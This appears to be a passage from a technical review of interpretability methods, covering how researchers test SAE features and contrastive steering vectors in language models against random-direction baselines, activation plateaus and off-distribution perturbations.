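A perturbation at an early layer passes through more layers before the output, so it tests more of the model's computation, but more layers can also suppress its effect. For this reason, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. They also tried perturbing layers 5, 10 and 20 and measuring at two earlier points, and their conclusion held each time.

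A push at the last token alone is easiest to analyse, because nothing else in the prompt changes. People who steer models usually push at every token, which makes the total disturbance much larger. For small pushes, the KL from pushing at ten tokens is around ten times the KL from pushing at one if the resulting logit changes are unrelated, and up to a hundred times if they reinforce one another. Position can also substitute for strength. Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse a harmless request with a single strong push at the first token of its answer.

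KL at the output measures only changes to the next-token prediction, and it depends on how confident that prediction was. With two possible tokens, a small change in the difference between their logits produces about 25 times as much KL when their probabilities are 50% each as when they are 99% and 1%. Inputs with uncertain predictions therefore contribute most of an average over many inputs. Distance between activations at a late layer doesn't have this problem, but it includes differences that never affect the output, and its scale also varies a lot between inputs. Taking the ratio of learned to random effects on each input before averaging reduces the scale problem for both measures.

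The two measures also produce differently shaped curves. In a network with no thresholds, reducing a small perturbation to a quarter of its size reduces the distance to a quarter but the KL to a sixteenth. A KL curve therefore looks flat near zero in any smooth network, and this flatness alone is not evidence of a plateau.

Researchers can report either the average effect at a fixed size or the size at which the effect crosses a threshold. A fixed size can fall where neither direction has any effect yet, or where both have reached their maximum. A threshold avoids this but compresses differences. Under the small-push formula, a ninefold gap in KL becomes a threefold gap in the size needed. That size is also undefined if the effect never reaches the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first used one threshold for all directions, but sensitivities measured by KL differed by a factor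 of up to about 70, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once. They switched to a separate threshold for each pair of directions, set at half the lower of the two maximum responses. This works for comparing mixtures of that pair, but the resulting angles can't be used to rank directions from different pairs.

### Activation plateaus

Plateaus are the clearest evidence that real models depart from the small-push formula. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for them because theories of computation in superposition predict that models correct small errors. They ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token pieces of web text, changed the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, and measured KL at the output. They started some runs from the real activation and others from a synthetic one, drawn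 from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, then pushed both in random directions.

Rotating a real activation barely changed KL until about 40 degrees, whereas rotating a synthetic one raised it immediately. KL curves begin flat anyway, so the result is interesting because of the comparison with synthetic starting points. Heimersheim, who wrote the report, cautioned that the result might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

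A second experiment started from real activations and compared pushes towards other real activations with pushes towards synthetic ones. The pushes towards real activations reached a KL of 0.5 at smaller angles, as one would expect if they concentrated the change in fewer features. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result after finding that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

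Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last token's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They did this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the distance between final activations. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They interpret this as two separate stable regions in the first case and a shared region in the second.

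Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper over training. In untrained models the curves were close to straight, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the plateaus. The plateaus are also not the small regions within which a network is close to linear, because one jump typically coincided with hundreds or thousands of sign changes among the gates in the last layer's MLP. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations instead of straight lines, so the exception may depend on the method or the model version.

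The distance between the perturbation and the readout also matters. In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) varied the perturbed layer and the readout layer separately in GPT-2 Large. With more layers in between, the plateaus were flatter and the jumps sharper, and early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones. Holding the output of every attention block fixed at its average over the whole path made little difference, but doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the plateaus. The curves were also almost the same in a version of the model retrained to work without the usual rescaling step.

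The same direction can therefore seem to have a threshold when the perturbation is at layer 2 and almost none when it is at layer 30, even though what the direction represents hasn't changed. Learned and random directions need to be tested with the same perturbation and readout layers, because effect sizes from different pairs of layers aren't comparable.

A plateau alone isn't evidence for any particular basis, since a model could suppress small changes equally in every direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two possible causes of such suppression: general robustness acquired in training, and a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the region where real ones lie.

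### Pushes that leave the range of real activations

Escaping a plateau takes a large perturbation, which can produce an activation that no text would. The model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) cite published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. They also compared natural activations with those produced by adding a mean difference, substituting an SAE reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. All three of these common methods shifted activations measurably away from the natural distribution.

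They call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs. In their example, four values, h₁ to h₄, feed three units, and each unit outputs a weighted sum of those values, or zero if the sum is negative. The network predicts class A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Real class-A activations switch on the first or second unit, and real class-B activations switch on none. The third unit's weighted sum is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive on a real activation.

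The contrastive vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class-B activation flips the answer to A, so the output alone doesn't show that the two flips happen through different units. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the flip happens only through the third unit, whereas for (0, 0, 1, 1) it happens through the first unit, which real class-A inputs use.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving each pushed activation to the nearest mixture of real class-A activations. The flip then disappears, which they take as confirmation that it was an artefact. But in their example, both pushed activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so the second flip disappears too. That point is the average of the two real class-A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A. An average of real activations can itself be unrealistic. They also recommend checking for units that no real input switches on, which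 does separate the two cases.

They also trained a patching method to keep patched activations close to natural ones, which reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. But they warn that smaller shifts don't rule out hidden pathways, and the method doesn't apply to a perturbation along a fixed direction.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, make the strictest version of the objection. They prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activation that results from adding a random or contrastive vector, because prompts form a countable set and their activations are therefore isolated points in a continuous space. But the theorem holds for a push of any length, even one too small to matter, so it can't separate reasonable pushes from excessive ones. In their experiments, the token whose activation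 came nearest to the steered one was usually the token already in the prompt. They leave the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones for future work.

Distance from natural activations matters more, but there is less evidence about it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its model of steering on the assumption that larger pushes move activations further from the natural region and degrade the language model's abilities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows the effect of leaving that region more directly, in a language model whose predictions followed a bell curve over numbers. Pushing activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 produced a mean of 500 along the way, but with a much wider spread than the model's natural predictions. A curved path through the activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to that of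 the natural predictions.

Finlayson and colleagues offer a partial reply. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared real activations with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. Real activations grew in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones often shrank. At each model's best layer, this difference alone was enough to tell the two apart almost perfectly. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth came to resemble that of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that later layers draw unusual activations back into natural regions. If so, most of the computation after a large push may be fairly normal.

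Growth in length is only one property, however, and an activation can return to a natural region unrelated to the direction's supposed meaning. To test whether the regions matter, the researchers steered English text towards Chinese, choosing each push's size so that the activation would land in the middle of the neighbouring region. On a kind of text they had not used for tuning, the model's top next token was clearly not Chinese in 6.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed size and 3.9% when they picked the best size for each token by its result. The modest gain over the best fixed size suggests that a push works better when it ends in a natural region.

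The objection also applies to the random pushes in a comparison, often more strongly. In the earlier example, the layer has ten busy dimensions with variance 10 and ninety quiet ones with variance 0.1. A push of length 1 is about 0.3 standard deviations along a busy axis and 3.2 along a quiet one. Most of an isotropic push lies in the quiet dimensions. At equal length, it therefore goes further outside the natural range than a learned push along the busy dimensions, and equal-KL matching may also lengthen it.

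Recording v·h on ordinary text takes little compute and shows where each push leaves the observed range. An effect that appears only outside that range is weak evidence about normal computation. Effects within the range are better evidence, but the pushed activation can still combine ordinary values in an unusual way, so it is also worth measuring how far it lies from its nearest neighbours among real activations.

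## Choosing the random directions to compare against

After deciding how large a perturbation to use, where to apply it and what to measure, a researcher needs random directions for comparison. The same learned direction can look exceptional or ordinary depending on how these are drawn, because different sampling methods give directions in very different parts of activation space.

### Six comparison families

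A comparison family is a set of random directions generated by the same rule. The table lists six rules, roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest. Each rule ends by scaling the result to length one.

| Family | Recipe | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Draw every entry from the same normal distribution | Nothing about the activations |
| Covariance-matched | Draw two synthetic activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and subtract one from the other | How much activations vary in each direction |
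| Real-difference | Take the activations at two random tokens from other texts, and subtract one from the other | The same, plus any clusters or features in real activations |
| Top-component | Add up the first k principal components with random normal weights | The subspace where activations vary most |
| Same-dictionary | Pick another vector from the same SAE | Where the method tends to place its vectors |
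| Sign-flipped | Recompute a contrastive direction after reversing each pair of examples with probability one half | The examples, the method and often much of the direction itself |

Isotropic directions are easy to draw, and some studies use only these. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for declining to answer with isotropic ones, which caused no clear change in how often the model abstained. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on the direction's specific orientation. They consider isotropic directions a suitable control because these are nearly perpendicular to the learned one, with an alignment of about 0 ± 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. But isotropic directions would be just as close to perpendicular to a meaningless direction, because their typical alignment with any fixed direction is about 1/√d, or 0.02 for that model's 2,560 dimensions. The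 test does show that not every perturbation of this size makes the model abstain, but many other directions along which the model's activations vary strongly might still do so.

A single random direction is an even weaker control, because one draw can't show whether its effect is typical of random directions. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested one random direction, which lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The learned direction had much larger effects, but the researchers describe the random direction as only a limited control.

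Covariance-matched directions tend to lie along the dimensions where activations vary most. Each is the difference between two synthetic activations, so their mean cancels and the direction depends only on the covariance. Its alignment with a fixed direction v has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of v's share of the total variance. If 4% of the variance lies along v, the standard deviation is about 0.2, compared with 0.036 for isotropic directions in GPT-2 Small.

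This family can fail when a few coordinates take extreme values, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found they do in a residual stream. If one coordinate carries 90% of the variance, a typical draw has an alignment of about 0.9 or −0.9 with it, so the researcher is comparing against nearly the same direction each time, up to sign. The researcher can detect this problem by computing the participation rank of the covariance matrix, which is only about 1.2 in this example.

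A difference of two real activations has the same covariance but also keeps whatever structure a normal distribution lacks. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, justify it with the hypothesis that an activation is a fixed bias plus a sum of features, x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x)·d_i. The difference is then

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [f_i(x₁) − f_i(x₂)]·d_i,

which has no bias and is a mixture of the features active in either text. Heimersheim and Mendel expected a couple of hundred features in such a mixture, about half of them with negative amounts. Negative amounts may mean little to later layers, so a real difference isn't purely a blend of things the model represents.

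Top-component directions lie within the span of the top k components and weight those components equally. If the learned direction also lies entirely in that subspace, its cosine similarity with the random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√k, or about 0.35 for k = 8.

But matching variance doesn't guarantee matching sensitivity. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) studied steering in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a curvature matrix whose main term is the sensitivity matrix F averaged over prompts. The 15 directions with the strongest curvature typically accounted for only 1% to 5% of a contrastive vector's squared length, but caused a disproportionate share of the change in the model's next-token predictions. A learned direction could therefore change the predictions more than top-component draws of equal length just because it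 aligns slightly more with the sensitive directions.

### The SAE errors that looked pathological

The best-known case where the choice of random directions changed the conclusion is Gurnee's 2024 finding about SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 Small. Depending on the layer, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as isotropic random points at the same distance from the original activations. The whole distribution of KL values shifted, so a few extreme tokens weren't responsible. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so errors accumulating over the text weren't the main cause. Gurnee called the errors pathological, but also suggested that isotropic noise might be a bad baseline.

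Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens and added covariance-matched and real-difference directions. Moving the activation in isotropic random directions again changed the output far less than the reconstructions did. But moving it the same distance in a covariance-matched or real-difference direction generally produced a KL close to that of the reconstruction. At layer 6, this was true for SAEs with various numbers of active features.

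In the blog version of the study, Daniel's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the reconstructions had a higher KL than covariance-matched points in some layers and a lower KL in others. Real-difference points had a slightly higher KL than covariance-matched ones in every layer. The study does not establish whether the variation across layers comes from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves.

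So most of the excess damage came from where the errors lay in activation space, as one of Gurnee's readers had suggested. The rival explanation was that KL spikes along feature directions and SAE errors point in those directions. If so, the errors should have done clearly more damage, at least on average, than mixtures of a couple of hundred features, but at layer 6 they did not.

Lee and Heimersheim also extended the error directions to lengths of up to 101, beyond the average distance of 82 between two real activations. For ordinary SAEs, the KL curve stayed close to the curve for covariance-matched random directions over the whole range. But for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the activation, the KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. These SAEs can have large errors as long as the errors lie in directions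 to which the model barely responds. Comparisons at lengths 30 and 90 could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same errors.

### Directions that subtract the original activation

Lee and Heimersheim also corrected a baseline from Heimersheim and Mendel's experiment with real and synthetic targets. Heimersheim and Mendel had pushed each activation towards another activation, in the direction x_target − x_base. Because this direction subtracts the original activation, the push removes what was there as well as adding something new.

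The removed part can be large. If the two activations have equal length and cosine similarity c, the direction from the original to the other has cosine similarity −√((1 − c)/2) with the original. For c = 0 this is −0.71, so the component that shrinks the original activation accounts for half of the push's squared length. For c = 0.5 it accounts for a quarter. Neither a difference between two unrelated activations nor an SAE vector has a built-in tendency to point against the original activation, so comparing either with x_target − x_base is unfair.

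Lee and Heimersheim tested both versions at layer 6 and found that the directions that included the original had clearly larger effects, for both real and synthetic targets. They relate this to an earlier observation that removing an SAE feature changes the output much more than doubling it.

After this correction, real and synthetic differences had almost the same effect, so Heimersheim lost confidence in the finding that pushes towards real activations have the stronger effect. It is unclear why the flaw would favour real targets, since both flawed directions subtract the same activation.

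### What later work found about SAE errors

Gurnee's ratios are now mainly of historical interest as evidence that SAE errors do unusual harm, but Gurnee's other claim, that the errors are systematic, has held up better. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict SAE errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original activation. A linear map fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. If the errors were random noise, both percentages would be near zero.

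They then split each error into the predictable part and the remainder and inserted each part into the model separately. Each part worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so neither was especially harmful. Engels and colleagues summarise the earlier exchange by saying that Gurnee's effect disappears with better baselines, which is a little too strong given how much the layers differed.

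### Other vectors from the same dictionary

For an SAE feature, the most direct comparison is with other features of the same SAE. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* to check a method for stopping models from leaking personal data. They fine-tuned three models on synthetic medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each model, layer and type of data, they chose the SAE feature whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct data. They then perturbed the activations by subtracting twice the feature's current contribution. For the controls, they kept the size of the perturbation at every token but replaced its direction with either a random isotropic one or that of one of 20 other live vectors from the same SAE.

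The 20-vector comparison gave three quite different results for names:

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Isotropic average | Same-SAE vectors with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |

The middle columns show changes in log-probability. At layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had more than twice the effect of isotropic noise, so it would have passed a test that used only that control. However, most of the other SAE vectors had even larger effects. At layer 16, the feature had a larger effect than every control, and removing it changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one percentage point.

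The Gemma row shows that the order of the six families isn't fixed. Isotropic perturbations did more damage there than the chosen feature, so this usually weak control was enough to reject the feature.

Random features from the same SAE are imperfect controls because, unlike the chosen feature, they are usually inactive at the tokens where the perturbation is applied. Subtracting the chosen feature therefore removes something present, while subtracting a control mostly pushes its reading below zero. Drawing controls only from features active at the same tokens would fix this, although there may be few of them.

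### Three families at equal KL

SteerCheck, published in August 2026, is the most detailed comparison of families of random directions so far. Luo and colleagues built one contrastive vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, and measured the effect on 128 questions. The score was the difference between the logits of the truthful and sycophantic answers. They drew 320 directions from each of three families and matched them to the vector at a KL divergence of about 0.1 on neutral text.

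The vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. The table compares this with the three families. "Alignment" is the cosine between a draw and the vector.

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Standard deviation of alignment | Alignment of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
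| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

On mean effect, the vector passed the test against the first two families but not the third. Four draws from the third family had larger mean effects than the vector, which was more than the team's preregistered criterion allowed. All four were close copies of the vector, with alignments to it between 0.80 and 0.93.

The isotropic alignments match the value expected from the dimension alone, 1/√5120 ≈ 0.014. If a fraction q of the vector's squared length lies in a k-dimensional subspace, its alignment with random directions in that subspace has a standard deviation of √(q/k). The value of 0.338 for the top eight components therefore implies that about 91% of the vector's squared length lies in eight of the 5,120 dimensions. Isotropic random directions usually have very little of their squared length in those eight dimensions.

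Isotropic pushes still raised the score by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the vector's effect. If the score responded linearly, a random direction v and its reverse −v would have opposite effects, and the average would be zero. The pushes must therefore be large enough to make the response nonlinear, perhaps because isotropic directions need a large push to reach the same KL. Reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90, nearly the opposite of the 4.23 from adding it, so little of the vector's effect is independent of sign. The 26.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the vector's effect is generic disturbance.

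Luo and colleagues had also required the vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, and the vector failed this requirement against all three families. They don't know how likely a good vector is to pass, so they treat the failure as an absence of proof rather than evidence that the vector is no better than random.

Results from other models show the same order. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested contrastive vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and push. For each combination, Raj drew 20 random directions from each family and checked whether the vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of their effects. The vector passed this test in 105 combinations against isotropic directions of equal length, 92 against isotropic directions of equal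 KL, and 79 against sign-flipped directions. For Llama 3.1, it passed against sign-flipped directions in only 17 of 32 combinations.

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Raj found average effects near zero in every family. But the averages combine pushes meant to strengthen a behaviour with pushes meant to weaken it, and count movement in the intended direction as positive, so a shift that random pushes caused regardless of their sign would largely cancel out. The sign-flipped family is harder to beat because its effects are more widely spread.

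### Why flipping signs preserves the target

Random directions make too weak a comparison when they differ from the learned direction in some irrelevant way, such as lying in dimensions with little activity. They can also contain so much of the learned direction that even a perfect one can't stand out. Sign-flipping often has this second problem, even though it breaks the link between the examples and the concept, and Luo and colleagues derived a simple formula that explains why.

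Let d_i be the difference between the two activations in pair i, let n be the number of pairs, and let u be the learned direction, which is the average of the d_i scaled to length one. A sign-flipped draw starts from

w = (1/n) · Σ ε_i·d_i,

where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The amount of w along u is (1/n) · Σ ε_i·p_i, where p_i = d_i·u. Its average is zero. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms vanish from its variance, and its standard deviation is rms(p_i)/√n, where rms stands for the root mean square over pairs. By the same reasoning, the typical length of w is rms(|d_i|)/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate standard deviation of the alignment:

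A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(|d_i|).

Collecting more pairs doesn't help because the √n cancels. More pairs make w shorter, but scaling it to length one or matching its KL restores its strength, including the part along u.

Suppose every pair difference is the same vector m plus noise that is perpendicular to m, unrelated between pairs, and √3 times as long as m. Each difference then has length 2|m| and a component of length |m| along m, so A is 0.5. With 10,000 pairs, the noise averages out and the learned direction is almost exactly m, but the sign-flipped draws' alignments with m still spread widely around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. A slightly overestimates this spread because the formula treats all draws as equally long, while draws with a large component along m are longer.

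For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.606 and the measured value was 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated 4,000 draws for each of 21 combinations of data and layer, using three sets of examples and two related series of Qwen models. A had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated values and an average error of 0.075. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Researchers can compute A from stored activations without running the model, so they can check in advance whether a sign-flipped comparison would be informative.

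Even when A is high, the sign-flipped test gives correct error rates if the two members of each pair would be interchangeable in the absence of the concept. But a high A makes the test hard to pass, so a failure is weak evidence about whether the direction is special.

One remedy is to balance the flips, as Luo and colleagues did in later experiments by reversing exactly eight pairs in each block of 16. Any part that all pairs share equally then cancels, and in the example with m and noise the alignment drops to zero. Only differences between the p_i can still cause alignment. Luo and colleagues had not measured how much alignment remained in their data, and they warn that the figures for independent flips don't apply to balanced ones.

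With balanced flips and 999 draws per family, a vector for continuing English text in French beat all three families in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including on the worst-affected items. A vector against toxic text passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. So a vector can pass a strict comparison, but none of the three passes survived a check that allowed the assumption behind the flips to be slightly wrong.

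### How much effect a partly aligned direction has

Because Luo and colleagues could reconstruct all 960 random directions, they could plot each direction's effect against its alignment with the vector. The table gives averages for groups of directions with similar alignments.

| Average alignment with the vector | Effect as a share of the vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 26% |
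| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with an alignment of only 0.3 with the vector had 73% of its effect. In 5,120 dimensions, an enormous range of directions have that alignment, and many of them would have a larger effect than isotropic random directions. Beating isotropic directions therefore shows that a direction is partly aligned with the one the model uses, but not that the model uses that direction rather than another 70 degrees away.

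Matching by KL probably explains much of the flatness. Take a direction with alignment c whose remaining part has no effect on the score. At equal length, a small push along it has c times the vector's effect. If the remaining part also disturbs the output less than the vector does, the direction needs a longer push to reach the same KL, and this raises its effect. Let r be the value of vᵀFv for the remaining part divided by its value for the vector. If F has no cross term between the two parts, the relative effect at equal KL is

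c / √(c² + (1 − c²)·r).

With r = 0.1, the formula gives about 70% at an alignment of 0.3 and 87% at 0.49, close to the measured 73% and 85%. Nobody has measured r here, and 0.1 is only a value that fits. But the formula suggests that comparing effects at equal length would separate the learned direction from its neighbours much better than comparing them at equal KL.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how closely a direction must align with the score's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, to pass. They built directions with a known alignment to the gradient and filled the rest with random components. The sycophancy vector had an alignment of 0.15. Constructed directions with an alignment of 0.05 raised the score by 2.50 on average, which was more than 95% of isotropic draws did. To reliably exceed the 95th percentile of all three families, a constructed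 direction needed an alignment of 0.20. Directions with a third of the vector's alignment could therefore pass when compared only with isotropic draws, while some directions about as aligned as the vector failed when compared with all three families.

The plot of effect against alignment covers one behaviour, one layer and one model. Luo and colleagues made it after seeing the main results. It pools three families that differ in more than their alignment, but within the sign-flipped family alone, the rank correlation between alignment and effect was 0.94, so pooling didn't create the relationship. How quickly the effect levels off in other settings remains unknown.

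### When the pairs differ in more than the concept

Even the strictest family of random directions can't correct a flaw in the examples. In the pairs behind the sycophancy vector, the truthful answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so the vector may partly represent saying "No". The sign-flipped comparison can't separate this from truthfulness, because flipping a pair reverses both. The other families can't either, because they don't use the pairs.

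Mirrored prompts can expose such a confusion. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They tested vectors in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, pushing along the vector raised the score for correcting a user who was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, as expected if the vector makes the model contradict people.

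## Measuring what the learned vectors do

A learned vector can fail a perturbation test in two ways. Pushing activations along the vector may change the output no more than pushing them in a random direction does, or it may change the output in a way that the vector's description doesn't predict. Most early experiments checked only for the first failure.

### SAE vectors against random noise

In Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey reported a preliminary test of SAE features. Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, Lindsey took inputs on which it was active, set its value to zero or doubled it, and recorded the average rise in the model's loss (how badly it predicts the actual next token). For a well-calibrated model, this average rise is close to the average KL. Lindsey compared these edits to feature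 values with other perturbations of the same length, including isotropic noise and stronger controls, and concluded that the model responds to feature values significantly more than chance would predict.

Removing a feature had a much larger effect than doubling it, so these changes were too large for the small-push formula. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues note in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) that dampening a feature had almost as much effect as removing it. Perhaps active features are usually just above a threshold, so raising them adds nothing and lowering them switches them off. But removing an active feature also removes part of the original activation, which may explain some of the difference between the effects of removal and random noise.

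Lee and Heimersheim avoided this problem by adding features that were not active anywhere in the text. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, features from every type of SAE changed the output more than isotropic directions did. Compared with covariance-matched directions, features from some SAE types and sparsity levels had larger effects, and others had smaller ones. Features from sparser SAEs, which use fewer features per token, had larger effects.

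End-to-end SAEs did no better than ordinary ones. This surprised Lee and Heimersheim, because training an SAE to preserve the model's output should favour vectors that matter for the output. Among SAEs with about 30 active features per token, those trained only on the output had the weakest features. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that these vectors are spread more evenly over the space, so they behave more like isotropic directions. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal sparsity may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active features.

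If the suspicion is right, these measurements mostly show where each dictionary's vectors lie as a group, which is all that average effects can show for small perturbations. The advantage of sparser SAEs could also come from where their vectors lie, because a tighter limit on how many vectors an SAE can use per activation favors placing them where activations vary most.

The pushes in this experiment were long enough to cross thresholds, but Lee and Heimersheim compared average curves, which can hide thresholds. If KL jumps at length 20 for one feature and at length 60 for another, their average rises in two smaller steps, and the average over thousands of features rises smoothly. They acknowledge that the shape of the individual curves may matter and that the patterns in those curves were less clear.

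### Activations rebuilt from SAE vectors

If SAE vectors are the model's units, it should be possible to combine them into an activation that behaves like a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 short prompts, they moved the last token's layer 1 activation in a straight line towards various targets. For each target, they recorded how far they had moved it when the final layer's activation was changing fastest.

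They built two kinds of synthetic target. For a plain mixture, they replaced each feature active in the original with another that is active about equally often, and kept the activation strengths. For a structured mixture, they also copied the angles between the strongest feature and each of the others. The table compares both with real activations and with points drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The last column gives the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of lengths for that target and for real targets, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

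| Target | Average length at the steepest change | Gap from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 |
| Structured mixture | 21.7 | 0.11 |
| Plain mixture | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Normal distribution | 26.2 | 0.45 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents", because the angles between active features also matter. But distance explains part of the difference between the two mixtures. The plain mixtures lay further from the starting points, and the difference shrank when the team measured each push as a fraction of the distance to its target. All the pushes also subtracted the original activation, as in the baseline that Lee and Heimersheim corrected, so the difference between the first and last rows is weak evidence that the model responds specially to features.

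The team then reversed the experiment, using the synthetic activations as starting points instead of targets. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Both kinds of mixture had less pronounced plateaus, even though the structured mixtures had looked almost real as targets. Imperfect SAE reconstruction explained very little of this difference.

Combining SAE vectors in realistic amounts doesn't produce a point that the model responds to as it does to its own activations. The vectors may be wrong, or they may be right but combined in ways that never occur. In the second case, they would be like a random string of English words, which doesn't behave like a sentence even though words are units of English.

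### Contrastive directions leave the plateau early

Contrastive directions gave a clearer result. After Shinkle and Heimersheim's study of plateaus, researchers compared contrastive directions, SAE vectors and random directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They built contrastive directions for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female from thirty matched prompts per class. They then rotated the last token's activation along the direction on ten new prompts from the first class, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer.

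The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated web texts, a stronger baseline than isotropic directions. Even so, the contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles in all five combinations of model and concept. The SAE vectors mostly behaved like the random directions, whether they came from the ten features most active on each prompt, features picked at random from the dictionary, or features active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin-related features added to English prompts. In Gemma, the gap between contrastive and other directions remained when the researchers added the directions instead of rotating, measured KL or cosine distance, or moved the perturbation to layer 8.

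In at least one case, the output also had the expected content when the effect was large. In Qwen, the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% at a rotation of around 20 degrees, close to the angle where the response curve peaked. The output began to change at about the angle where the activation left its plateau.

The threshold account predicts this result, because averaging over thirty pairs cancels most of what is particular to each text and leaves a push concentrated on one concept. But a push along a concept with a large effect could also leave the plateau early even if the model doesn't treat that direction specially. The language of a text affects nearly every next token, so the model should be very sensitive to it, and a smaller angle should produce the same change at the readout. Measuring the ratio of contrastive to random effects at the smallest pushes would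 help distinguish the two accounts.

Contrastive pushes also have an advantage over random differences because they remove a feature that is present in the activation. Pushing an English prompt from English to Mandarin removes English as well as adding Mandarin, whereas a difference between two unrelated texts removes features that the prompt mostly doesn't have. Rotation equalises the overall loss of the original activation, but not this selective loss. A fairer comparison would use random differences in which the subtracted activation comes from another English prompt.

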